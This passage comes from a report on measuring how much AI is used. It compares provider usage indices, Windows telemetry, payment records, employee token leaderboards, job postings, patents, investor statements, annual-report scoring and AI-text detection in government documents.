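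Companies will also object that the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals could estimate a developer's costs and growth from its chip-hours. Because so few companies rent AI chips on a very large scale, a confidentiality rule like the IFR's might hide most of the interesting figures. A statistical office could still collect them in confidence and publish only broad totals. OpenAI has also published its own power capacity for three years in a row, which weakens the objection.

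Small models are harder to track because many of them, like the insurer's open-weight model, run outside the cloud. As costs fall, ordinary office computers will be able to do work that needed a data centre a year or two earlier. Reports from cloud providers would then cover a shrinking share of simple tasks, such as summarising a letter, but would still cover the most demanding work.

Finally, if the reports only have to cover large customers, some will divide their work among several accounts, subsidiaries or countries to stay below the threshold. This is easier with inference than with training, because separate requests don't depend on one another, whereas the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly. For national statistics, the solution is to cover customers of every size, so that ten small accounts add up to the same total as one large account. This doesn't help a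 security agency find a particular user.

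## What do usage records and spending data show?

Cloud companies know how many chips an AI developer rents, but only the developer knows what customers do with its models. A few developers now publish usage statistics from their own records, with more detail than any survey could collect. But each set of statistics covers only one company's customers, and the company decides what to release.

### What a provider can see

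When an employee of the Seoul insurer sends a request to a chat product, the provider records the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. It can estimate the country, and often the region, from the IP address. A business account also includes a company name and a billing address.

The provider also has the text of conversations. Nobody could read millions of them, so providers use a language model as a classifier, which sorts them into categories such as work and personal use. Providers then publish totals for large groups, which gives individual users some protection.

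A provider can see that its model drafted a letter refusing an insurance claim, but not whether the insurer sent it. The provider also doesn't know the user's job unless the user mentions it. API records have even less context. Anthropic (2026) explains that nothing links an API request to earlier ones, so the company can only classify single pairs of request and answer.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

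Since 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed series of this kind. For the January 2026 report, it randomly sampled one million conversations from its consumer chat product and one million API records, all from about a week in November 2025. Claude then matched them to tasks in O*NET, a US database of the tasks in each occupation. The most common task was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of the conversations and about 10% of the API records.

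This matching identifies the task, not the worker. If a claims handler asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet macro, the conversation will probably count as programming. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of them to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers may have been more willing to respond, but Anthropic's explanation is that they mostly use Claude for things other than managing. A ministry that used the index to see which occupations use AI would therefore miss most of the managers.

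Anthropic also classifies how people work with Claude. Automation means the user hands over a task, either with one instruction ("directive" use) or with some feedback along the way. Augmentation means the user learns something, works on a task together with Claude, or asks it to check their own work. In the data for the September 2025 report (Anthropic, 2025), automation had overtaken augmentation in the chat product. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again.

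| Chat conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive use (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

In the API records for November, about three-quarters of use was automation, as one would expect, since most API requests come from programs. The chat figures alone therefore understate how much work people hand over to Claude.

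Automation is still a rough guide to delegation, because a request to translate a paragraph counts as automation but leaves Claude very little to decide. Anthropic therefore added a separate score for autonomy, from 1 to 5. In the June report, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but only a single human prompt in Claude Code.

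The autonomy score is one of the best available measures of delegation, but it covers only decisions made within a session. The score is the same whether or not a clerk at the insurer rereads everything Claude writes.

The scores also depend on Claude's judgement of its own conversations, as does Anthropic's estimate that Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks in chat and 49% in the API. A researcher checked the chat classifiers by rating a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Anthropic checked the API classifiers using internal and artificial examples. It describes the results as directionally accurate, so they can support a claim that one kind of task is more complex than another, but they don't establish 67% as a precise success rate.

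### Why the reports are hard to compare

With a million conversations, the sampling error on these shares is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so it can't explain the fall in automation from 49% to 45%. But the fall doesn't necessarily mean that users changed their habits. Between August and November, Anthropic added memory and file creation, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude for longer. It also replaced the classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says that such replacements usually have modest effects, but the fall is small enough that a modest effect could explain part of it. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would show how much of the fall came from the new classifier.

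In the March 2026 report, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chat conversations in November to 19% in February, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that people were using Claude for a wider range of things. Part of the fall happened because programmers had moved from chat to Claude Code, whose requests counted as API traffic. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. An afternoon spent fixing one error, which might once have produced a single chat conversation, could now produce dozens of API records in several categories.

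Coursework fell from 19% of chat conversations to 12% over the same three months because students in some countries were on holiday during the week that Anthropic sampled. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because many new users had signed up. The average US wage for the tasks in the sample fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, partly because of these changes and partly because programmers had switched products. Someone who looked only at the wage figure might attribute the whole drop to AI spreading to lower-paid work.

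Forecasts based on a few such samples are fragile. In January, Anthropic estimated that US states would reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend of the previous three months continued. In March, with three more months of data, it raised the estimate to five to nine years.

By June, Anthropic had replaced the seven-day samples with continuous sampling. The new data show that a single week can be misleading. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use also rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends.

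Continuous sampling is clearly better, but it makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. The June report also combines chat with Cowork and sorts conversations into more than 30 kinds of output, such as explanations (17%) and documents or reports (15%). Anthropic expects further changes and calls classifying Claude's work "a moving target".

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Anthropic's records can't show how many people use AI, because most AI users aren't its customers. Microsoft can see more of them because Windows computers send it diagnostic data, known as telemetry, unless their owners opt out. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, used this telemetry to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 economies. They counted visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as well as Microsoft's own Copilot.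 The basic formula is:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

Each part needs adjustments. For the first, Microsoft ignores anyone who uses their computer for less than 90 minutes a month, since including them would lower the result. It then corrects for countries where few people share their data by mixing the local figure with the world average. If 60% of users worldwide share data but only 15% do so in one country, Microsoft would give the local figure a weight of 15/60, or 25%, and the world average the other 75%. If half the users in the local sample used AI and the world average was 20%, the adjusted figure would be 27.5%.

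For the second part, Microsoft estimates the number of computers and tablets per working-age person and rescales it so that the country with the fewest gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The result is not literally the share of people with a computer.

Microsoft's boldest assumption is that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same ratio as internet traffic overall. If 20% of people in a country use AI on a computer and traffic is evenly divided, Microsoft would assume that 20% use AI on a phone. It also assumes that using AI on one device doesn't make someone more likely to use it on the other, so 4% would do both and the total would be 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%. But if everyone who uses AI on a phone also uses it on a computer, the correct total is 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably larger than they assume and expect a slight overestimate,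 but the error could be large.

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide, and 31.3% in the United States, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Those figures rose to 18.8% and 33.0% in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). South Korea's rate rose from 37.1% to 40.6%.

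Microsoft's figure of 31.3% for the United States looks too low. In the November 2025 survey of US workers, 41% used generative AI for their jobs. About seven in ten working-age Americans have a job, so those workers alone would be roughly 29% of the working-age population. That would leave only about two percentage points for students, people without jobs and workers who use AI only at home. Some of the workers may have exaggerated, but Microsoft also has to guess at what people do on Macs and phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the metric also leaves out AI features inside other software.

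Comparisons between countries can also go wrong. Eurostat found that Danish firms were the most likely in the EU to use AI, but Misra and colleagues put Denmark at 27%, behind eight other EU countries, including Hungary. Both rankings could be right, because Eurostat's covers firms and the other covers people. But Misra and colleagues mention that opting out of sharing data is especially common in parts of Europe, and if many Danes opt out, the adjustment would also pull Denmark's figure towards the much lower world average.

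Of the 147 economies, 36 had too little data for their own estimate and received a regional average. Burundi, Eritrea and Ethiopia all have a rate of 6.37% for this reason. Dividing that rate by the small share of Burundi's population that is online gives the implausible result that 55% of its internet users use AI, compared with 46% in Norway. Misra and colleagues list the 55% figure in their full table but exclude economies with regional averages when they analyse use among people with internet access.

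Microsoft's metric is best at detecting sudden changes. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025, Microsoft's estimate for China rose from 8% to 20% within months, long before a yearly survey would have detected the change. Telemetry from parts of China is limited, so the exact figures are doubtful, but such a large rise is hard to explain as an error. Slow changes are harder to interpret because people who switch from a website to a phone app disappear from the desktop data even if they use AI just as much.

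### ChatGPT, a model marketplace and company cards

In September 2025, OpenAI published *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by its researchers and outside economists. The study used classifiers to sort about a million conversations from consumer accounts. By July 2025, 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT every week.

The study reports totals as well as shares, which shows that work use grew even as its share of messages fell. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages about work fell from 47% to 27%, but the total number of messages grew almost sixfold, so the number about work rose from 213 million a day to 716 million. These counts are too low for ChatGPT as a whole because the study left out the accounts that companies buy for their staff.

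Programming made up only about 4% of ChatGPT messages, while computing and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude's chat conversations. Messages and conversations are different units, and the categories don't match exactly, but neither difference explains a gap that large. The two companies attract different users, so an analyst with records from only one of them would get a misleading picture of how much people use AI for programming.

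A marketplace avoids part of this problem because it sells models from many companies. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one API. *State of AI* (2025), its study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered more than 100 trillion tokens and found that open-weight models processed about a third of them by late 2025. Few other public datasets cover open-weight models. But OpenRouter appeals most to developers who like to switch between models, and a bank under contract to one provider has no reason to use it. More than half of the open-weight models' tokens went to role-play and similar creative writing, a share that is unlikely to hold across the economy.

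Payment records can also cover many suppliers at once. Ramp, the company whose blog criticised the Census survey's old question, provides cards and pays bills for tens of thousands of American businesses. Its AI Index measures the share of these businesses that pay for an AI product or service in a given month. By September 2026 that share was above half, about twice the Census Bureau's rate.

Ramp's rate is higher than the Census survey's, even though it leaves out firms that use AI without paying for it. The most likely reason is that Ramp's customers are unusual, since a firm that has moved its expenses to a young financial technology company is probably quicker to buy other new software too. But the Census survey may also undercount AI use, because the person who answers the questionnaire may not know about a subscription that appears in the company's card records. Comparing Ramp's records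 with the same firms' survey answers would show how much each explanation contributes.

A payment shows only that somebody bought AI. The insurer's bill for 400 chat licences would be the same whether 120 employees used them or none did. Spending on an API tracks use more closely, though falling prices distort the relationship.

### Which uses leave a record

The table shows where the Seoul insurer's AI use would appear if statisticians had access to each kind of record. It assumes employees work on Windows computers and share their diagnostic data.

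| AI use at the insurer | AI provider's records | Windows telemetry | Company card data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat through the company account | Yes, under the insurer's name | Yes | Yes |
| Chat through private accounts | Yes, as private individuals | Yes | No |
| Claims tool that uses an API | Yes, under the insurer's name | No | Yes |
| AI feature in the accounting program | Yes, under the software supplier's name | No | No |
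| Open-weight model on the insurer's server | No | No | No |

No column covers every row, and the last row has no record outside the firm. Adding the columns together wouldn't help much, because the company chat account appears in all three and nobody outside the firm could tell it was the same account.

When a request comes through OpenRouter, the model's developer can't see who the final user is. Large cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms develop. Anthropic's API figures cover only direct traffic, so the Economic Index omits firms that use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Large firms often prefer to buy AI from a cloud company they already have a contract with, so the missing customers may well be bigger and more cautious than those in the sample.

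Tokens are a poor measure of AI use even where the records are complete. In OpenRouter's data, the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens of input to more than 6,000 in little over a year, and the average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400. The total number of tokens would have nearly quadrupled even if the number of requests had stayed the same. Developers had started to send whole documents and code files, and more of the answers came from reasoning models.

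Some of those extra tokens do reflect more valuable work. In the June report, Anthropic found that conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations generally used more tokens. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks used only a twentieth as many. The relationship may hold on average across hundreds of occupations, but it is no use for judging whether one firm or profession does more with AI than another.

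Counting people's activity can miss the most intensive use altogether. An employee counts as an active user of Microsoft's Copilot after one deliberate action in 28 days, according to *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), a paper on measuring AI use inside companies. Young also cites an analysis by the workplace monitoring company ActivTrak, which found that 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools.

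Worse, usage can fall because delegation has succeeded. Once an agent runs on a schedule, employees stop sending requests, and Young points out that the usage curve then looks the same as if they had given up on the tool. At the insurer, handlers might paste 200 letters a day into a chat window until the firm connects the claims tool, and chat use would then collapse in the month when AI took over the most work. The blog posts that took 13 rounds in chat but one prompt in Claude Code suggest that this is already happening on a small scale.

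### What providers choose to publish

Robot manufacturers have to answer the same questionnaire every year, whereas AI providers choose which questions to answer and can change or drop one when the answer becomes inconvenient. Young makes a similar point about the dashboards software vendors give their customers, which measure the vendor's product in terms the vendor defines and can revise.

Anthropic's Economic Index consists almost entirely of shares and other relative measures rather than totals. Computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude's chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. The number of these conversations rose by 70% if total conversations doubled over that time, but fell by 15% if the total stayed flat. Anthropic knows which is closer to the truth, but outsiders can't work it out from the index. The country figures have the same limitation. Anthropic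 divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country's score can fall while its use of Claude grows.

Companies may keep totals private for commercial reasons, but they also have reasons to publish figures that make AI look useful and popular. OpenAI, for example, announced that it had 700 million weekly users. Microsoft, which sells AI, ranks countries by their rates of AI use, giving governments near the bottom a reason to encourage more of it.

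None of this shows that the published figures are wrong. Anthropic reported that its model failed at about half of API tasks, and that its August data had exaggerated the move towards automation. A company that only wanted good publicity would have left both out. Anthropic also releases data to other researchers, but they can only analyse what the company has already selected and classified. They can't draw a new sample, check the labels against the conversations or ask about a use that the company didn't include. A statistical office with the power to set the questions would learn more from the same records than several years of voluntary reports have provided.

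### When employers set targets for AI use

Employees can also inflate the figures. Young warns that people who know their use is being measured "can perform adoption" by sending requests they don't need and keeping sessions open for show. Several large technology companies gave their staff a reason to do this in 2026.

The Decoder reported that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began to track token use on internal leaderboards. Some staff responded by giving the company's AI tool trivial tasks to raise their totals, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article citing the Financial Times. Amazon told employees that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching it anyway, and that suspicion is enough to encourage employees to inflate their use.

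A Meta employee built a leaderboard ranking staff by token use on their own initiative, Fortune (2026) reported. "Claudeonomics" covered more than 85,000 staff and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Their total use reached 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per employee per day. OpenRouter's study of AI use around the world covered only about 100 trillion tokens. Some employees left agents running for hours to improve their position, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. The leaderboard came down soon after the press wrote about it.

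Staff can inflate their AI use without chasing a prize. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating token use to avoid appearing on the company's dashboards as someone who "uses too little AI".

Managers have a reason to set such targets, since people rarely change how they work unless pushed, as the analyst Gil Luria told Fortune, though he also thought Amazon's approach was unhealthy. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the company's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens, Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang has a financial interest in engineers using more of them.

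Padding also inflates usage figures outside the company that encouraged it. When a Meta employee leaves a purchased AI model running overnight, the model's provider logs the requests, bills for them and counts the tokens in its own statistics, with nothing in the log to show that the requests were pointless. None of the reports on Amazon or Meta estimates how much of the total was padding. It is probably small compared with AI use worldwide, and Luria doubted that big technology companies accounted for an outsized share of AI developers' revenue. It could matter much more for statistics on AI use in the software industry or on use per programmer.

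Young proposes measures that are harder to fake, such as whether a team keeps using AI for many weeks, in sessions of at least 12 turns, and completes its tasks. These would catch someone who sends a chatbot one trivial request a week, but might not catch an agent that runs all night on an invented but solvable task. Young has tested the method only on simulated employees, whose behaviour the same project designed, and says the thresholds still need checking against real companies. Young also expects the measure to get worse once a firm turns it into a target.

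By the summer of 2026, several companies were trying to lower their token counts because of the cost. Uber had used up its token budget for the year early, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped their staff's usage and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. In October, Amazon told its engineers that using more tokens was not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. If staff respond to the caps by cutting pointless requests first, token counts at these companies will fall while the amount of useful work AI does stays the same.

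## What do job postings, patents, company statements and AI-written text show?

AI providers and employers decide who can see their usage records, but firms and governments also leave public traces of AI in job postings, patent applications, statements to investors and published documents. Researchers can collect these traces without anyone's permission, and some go back decades. However, most of them record something other than the use of AI.

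Babina's review helps sort these sources by whether a firm invents AI, builds the ability to use it in-house, buys it from someone else, or only has investors who believe it has AI. The Seoul insurer buys most of its AI, and buying leaves the fewest public traces.

| Trace | What it mostly records | When the insurer would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | Building the ability in-house | If it advertises for someone with AI skills |
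| Patents | Inventing AI | Almost never |
| Trademarks | Selling a product based on AI | If it launches one under a new name |
| Statements to investors | What investors may come to believe | If it has public shareholders and mentions AI |
| AI-written text | Using AI to write | If it publishes something AI drafted |

Company card data such as Ramp's record purchases, but nothing in the table does so directly. This gap also affects research on what AI does for firms. Castellacci's review includes 17 studies that consider whether firms built or bought their AI. In 11 of them, the choice of data determined the answer, because patent records contain only developers and a vendor's records contain only buyers. Calvino and Fontanelli's study of French firms is one of the few to compare the two groups. Developers were more productive even after accounting for the kind of firm that develops AI, but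 buyers were not. Results from patent data may therefore be a poor guide to what most firms can expect from AI.

### Job postings

The simplest way to find AI jobs is to search job postings for terms such as "machine learning". Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, does this for the United States and counts a firm as an AI adopter if at least one of its postings mentions AI. By that definition, the share of firms that were adopters rose from about 2% in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025.

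A keyword search can't distinguish an engineer who builds AI from a receptionist at a company that calls itself "AI-powered" in every advertisement. Researchers using skill-based methods try to solve this by choosing a few core AI skills, such as machine learning, and calculating how often every other skill appears alongside them. If 80 of 100 postings that list a programming tool also list a core AI skill, the tool scores 0.8, while spreadsheets might score 0.01. The average score of the skills in a posting shows how closely the job is related to AI, and the receptionist's would be close to zero. New tools also get a score without anyone having to add them to a list.

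Almost 90% of AI job postings on Indeed in 2025 came from 1% of hiring firms. Among the 1% of firms with the most postings, about half mentioned AI at least once, compared with 1.3% of firms in the bottom third.

Part of that difference arises because firms with more postings have more chances to mention AI in at least one. If every posting had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, regardless of employer, a firm with five postings would have about a 5% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 500 would have a 99% chance. Indeed Hiring Lab also measures firm size by number of postings, so large firms would seem more likely to adopt AI even if they weren't. The 90% figure is harder to explain this way, but judging it requires knowing what share of all postings the same 1% of firms placed.

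Indeed Hiring Lab also reports that AI appeared in 41% of adopters' postings by late 2025, up from 25% in 2018. This is an average of each firm's share, so a firm whose only posting mentions AI contributes 100%. The figure doesn't mean that 41% of the jobs at these firms involve AI.

The Census survey found about three times as many firms using AI at the end of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes part of the gap to AI features in everyday software, which a firm can use without hiring anyone to run them. The insurer, for example, might advertise for an engineer to maintain its open-weight model, but not for anyone to run the supplier's claims tool or use the 400 chat licences, which require no special training. If it hired no engineer, it would have no AI postings.

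Postings can also mislead when AI replaces hiring. Suppose the insurer places 20 advertisements a year, including two for AI engineers and ten for claims clerks. Once AI does most of the clerks' checking, the insurer stops hiring clerks. The share of its postings that mention AI doubles from 10% to 20%, although it is hiring no more AI staff than before. If a supplier then takes over the engineers' work, the insurer's AI postings fall to zero and it no longer counts as an adopter, even though it relies on AI more than ever.

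CVs avoid some of these problems because they show who works at a firm rather than who it hoped to hire. An AI team that a company recruited in 2022 still appears in CVs from 2026, when the company may have no vacancies. But people write their own CVs and have a reason to add AI skills to them. Like postings, CVs miss firms that buy AI instead of building it.

### Patents and trademarks

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention in exchange for describing it publicly. To count AI patents, researchers must first decide which ones qualify. They can search for keywords, use the categories that patent offices assign, or train a model on examples that people have already sorted. The US patent office took the last approach for its AI dataset, running classifiers on 13.2 million documents to find eight kinds of technology, including machine learning, computer vision, speech and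 AI hardware.

Estimates of AI's share of patents depend heavily on how AI patents are identified. Hötte and colleagues compared four methods and found that the share of US patents classed as AI ranged from 3% to 17%, as Castellacci notes. Two researchers using the same patents could therefore produce estimates of AI invention that differ almost sixfold.

Before companies published records of AI use, researchers also used patents to estimate which jobs AI would affect. In 2020, the economist Michael Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents. He then looked for similar pairs in O*NET, the task database that Anthropic later used. Webb considered an occupation more exposed to AI if its tasks resembled the patents more often.

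The score was a sensible basis for a forecast with the data available at the time, but it measures what inventors were trying to get machines to do, and people may use the resulting technology very differently. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) analysed four million interactions with Claude and found that 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of the interactions. They point out that patents, surveys and job postings track innovation, investment and demand for skills, but not whether people apply AI to a given task.

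Patent data also lag, because patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it. An application filed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have become public around May 2024. Approval can take even longer, and a company may never use an invention it has patented.

Firms also have strategic reasons to file or not to file for patents. A company might patent an idea it doesn't plan to use, either to block a competitor or to have something to bargain with in a lawsuit. Another might keep its best method secret because a patent would reveal it. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) lists secrecy and strategic use among the limits of both patents and trademarks. It adds that patents cover only inventions that are new to the world, which come mainly from large firms and high-tech specialists.

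Castaldi and colleagues propose trademarks as a complement. Companies file trademarks when they bring a product to market, and each filing includes a short description of the goods or services, which researchers can search for AI terms. One example is CVskiller, which uses AI to evaluate the skills in job applicants' CVs. More Italian firms had AI trademarks than AI patents. The two groups were different companies, and those with trademarks more often worked in services.

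Trademarks come closer to deployment because they show that a product is on sale or soon will be, but they don't show whether anyone has bought it. Companies write the product descriptions in trademark applications for the trademark office rather than for customers, so they have less reason to exaggerate than on their websites, though some may still want to impress competitors or market analysts.

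### What companies tell investors

Exaggeration is a much bigger problem in statements to investors. In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) defines the term as exaggerated or false claims about a firm's investment in AI. Li found that the share of US public firms mentioning AI on quarterly earnings calls, where managers present results to investors, rose from almost zero in 2016 to about 20% by mid-2024.

Li checked whether firms' statements about AI matched their staffing, using 721 firms outside the technology industry that had discussed AI on at least one call. Li used ChatGPT to sort the passages about AI and kept only those about current, in-house work that needed skilled staff. Li then compared how much each firm talked about AI with the share of its staff who had AI-related jobs, according to their CVs.

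Firms that talked more about AI on earnings calls did not go on to hire more AI staff, even two years later. Firms with more AI staff later filed more AI patents, but firms that only talked more about AI did not file significantly more. Talk was still associated with higher share prices in the days around the call. Over the following 180 trading days, investors marked down firms that had talked about AI without hiring for it. Managers whose pay depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without adding AI staff, which suggests that some of the exaggeration was deliberate.

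Some of these firms may not have been exaggerating, despite the mismatch. A firm with no AI staff might use a bought AI tool, and ChatGPT might mistake a manager's description of it for in-house work. Li's results therefore cast more doubt on earnings calls as a measure of in-house ability than as a measure of AI use in general.

Some claims have been plainly false. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed to use AI to predict which companies were "about to make it big", and another adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said that both had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not (Carrier Management, 2024). Delphia paid $225,000 of the combined $400,000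 in penalties, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for ‘AI Washing’ Marketing Violations*.

Later in 2024, the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, its chief executive and a board member over claims that the adviser used AI for automated trading, as the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) reported. Some company officers have since faced civil and criminal charges at the same time. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

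These cases show that a count of firms that mention AI will include some that don't use it. They can't show how common AI-washing is, because the three advisers had made AI a selling point, whereas many companies only mention it in passing, and it is hard to prove that a company isn't "exploring AI solutions".

Enforcement can also change how often companies mention AI. If company lawyers respond to the SEC by deleting claims about AI, mentions will fall while use stays the same. Mentions could also rise, because SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. A cautious company might respond by adding a standard paragraph about AI whether or not it uses much.

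### Scoring annual reports

Annual reports to the SEC (10-K filings) are more reliable than earnings calls, because US law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in them and managers have less freedom over what to include. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used the filings of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They extracted every paragraph with an AI keyword and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company for each year.

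| Score | Meaning | Example from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign that the company uses AI | Everest expects new rules on technologies such as AI to raise its costs |
| 2 | Exploring AI or preparing for it | Best Buy trains staff in AI so that they can help customers |
| 3 | AI in specific products or processes | Fiserv uses AI for customer service and to limit fraud |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected financial results | FedEx links AI to greater efficiency and is testing AI-enabled sorting robots |
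| 5 | AI at the core of strategy and results | Meta uses AI to rank content and improve its advertising tools |

In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, 10% scored 4 and 18% scored 1. About two-thirds of those that scored 5 were in the technology sector. In 2022, only 5% of the companies scored 4 or 5.

This is a clear improvement on counting mentions, which would treat Everest and Meta alike. But the score still depends on what a company chooses to emphasise. In the passages that Yu and colleagues quote, Fiserv describes several current uses and gets a 3, while FedEx gets a 4 partly for equipment it is still testing. The difference is whether the company connects AI with money. That is a reasonable sign of commitment, but a company can also write more about savings because investors want to hear about them.

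Yu and colleagues found that industries' average scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Census survey's rates for 2023 and 2024, and 0.87 with the share of Ramp's customers that paid for AI in 2025. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measures rose and fell exactly in step. These are good results for a method that needs only public documents, especially as the Census survey and Ramp cover mostly smaller firms.

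They support comparisons between industries more than judgements about single companies. If half the banks exaggerated their AI use and the other half played it down, the average for banks could still be right. Yu and colleagues also checked individual scores by hand and found them largely consistent with common expectations. For example, six of the seven largest technology companies have scored 5 every year since 2023, and the exception is Apple, which people widely regard as behind on AI. But a company's reputation for AI comes partly from its own statements, so this is a weak test.

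Companies' financial accounts are less helpful. Yu and colleagues found no clear relationship between a company's AI score and its capital spending, possibly because most companies use AI through APIs or cloud services rather than building their own data centres.

### AI-written text in government documents

Unlike the other traces, text that AI helped to write comes from using AI rather than from inventing it, hiring for it or talking about it. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used such text to study governments, which often reveal little about their AI use. They compare this approach to that of the economist Armen Alchian, who used share prices in 1954 to work out that the hydrogen bomb's fusion fuel was lithium.

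Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 public documents from six Chinese and four American sources. Some dated from 2021, before language models were widely used, and the rest from 2024 to 25 April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections, classified each section, and calculated what fraction of the text appeared to be AI-generated.

In 2021, that fraction was close to zero for all ten sources. By 2026, Pangram flagged about 7% of the text in the average Chinese document (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% in the average American one (1% to 11%). Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing.

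| Source, 2026 | Average fraction flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| News from DARPA, the US military research agency | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The near-zero results for 2021 are the best evidence that the rise is real, since a detector that often mistook official prose for AI writing would have flagged the older documents too. The difference between the two countries means much less, because the intervals overlap almost completely. Pangram's maker, which helped fund the study, reports that the detector performs well in Chinese, but there is little independent evidence of this.

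Where the AI-written text appeared may be more informative than how much there was. In China, there were strong signs of AI writing at a regulator and a ministry that make policy. In the United States, there were none in documents from the White House science office or in documents about AI in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The American signs came from publications further from policymaking, such as *Military Review*, which publishes essays by serving officers and defence researchers. Its score therefore reflects how individual authors write more than how the Army runs.

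Some of these results rest on very few documents. DARPA's score of 0.08 comes from 13 articles, and one wholly AI-written article among them would produce about that score. The White House science office contributed five documents in 2026, but each source has equal weight, so those five count for a quarter of the American average. If AI had written one of them, that average would have doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

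The sample isn't typical of government writing either, because Atkinson and O'Bryan selected the documents from several sources by searching for AI terms. Officials who work on AI may well use AI more than their colleagues do. Atkinson and O'Bryan present the study as a pilot, and it is best read as a test of whether the method works.

Its main advantage is that outsiders can repeat it without a government's help. The official inventory of US agencies' AI uses leaves out the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, which both *Military Review* and DARPA belong to.

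### AI in papers, peer reviews and news

Atkinson and O'Bryan describe two studies in which Liang and colleagues estimated the share of AI-modified text in much larger collections without judging each document. Liang and colleagues (2024) found that AI had probably modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. Liang and colleagues (2025) then applied the method to scientific papers and found rapid uptake across disciplines.

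A simplified example with a single word shows how such an estimate works. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences by people and 11% of sentences by AI. If it appears in 2% of the sentences in a new collection, the share of AI sentences is:

(2 − 1) / (11 − 1) = 10%

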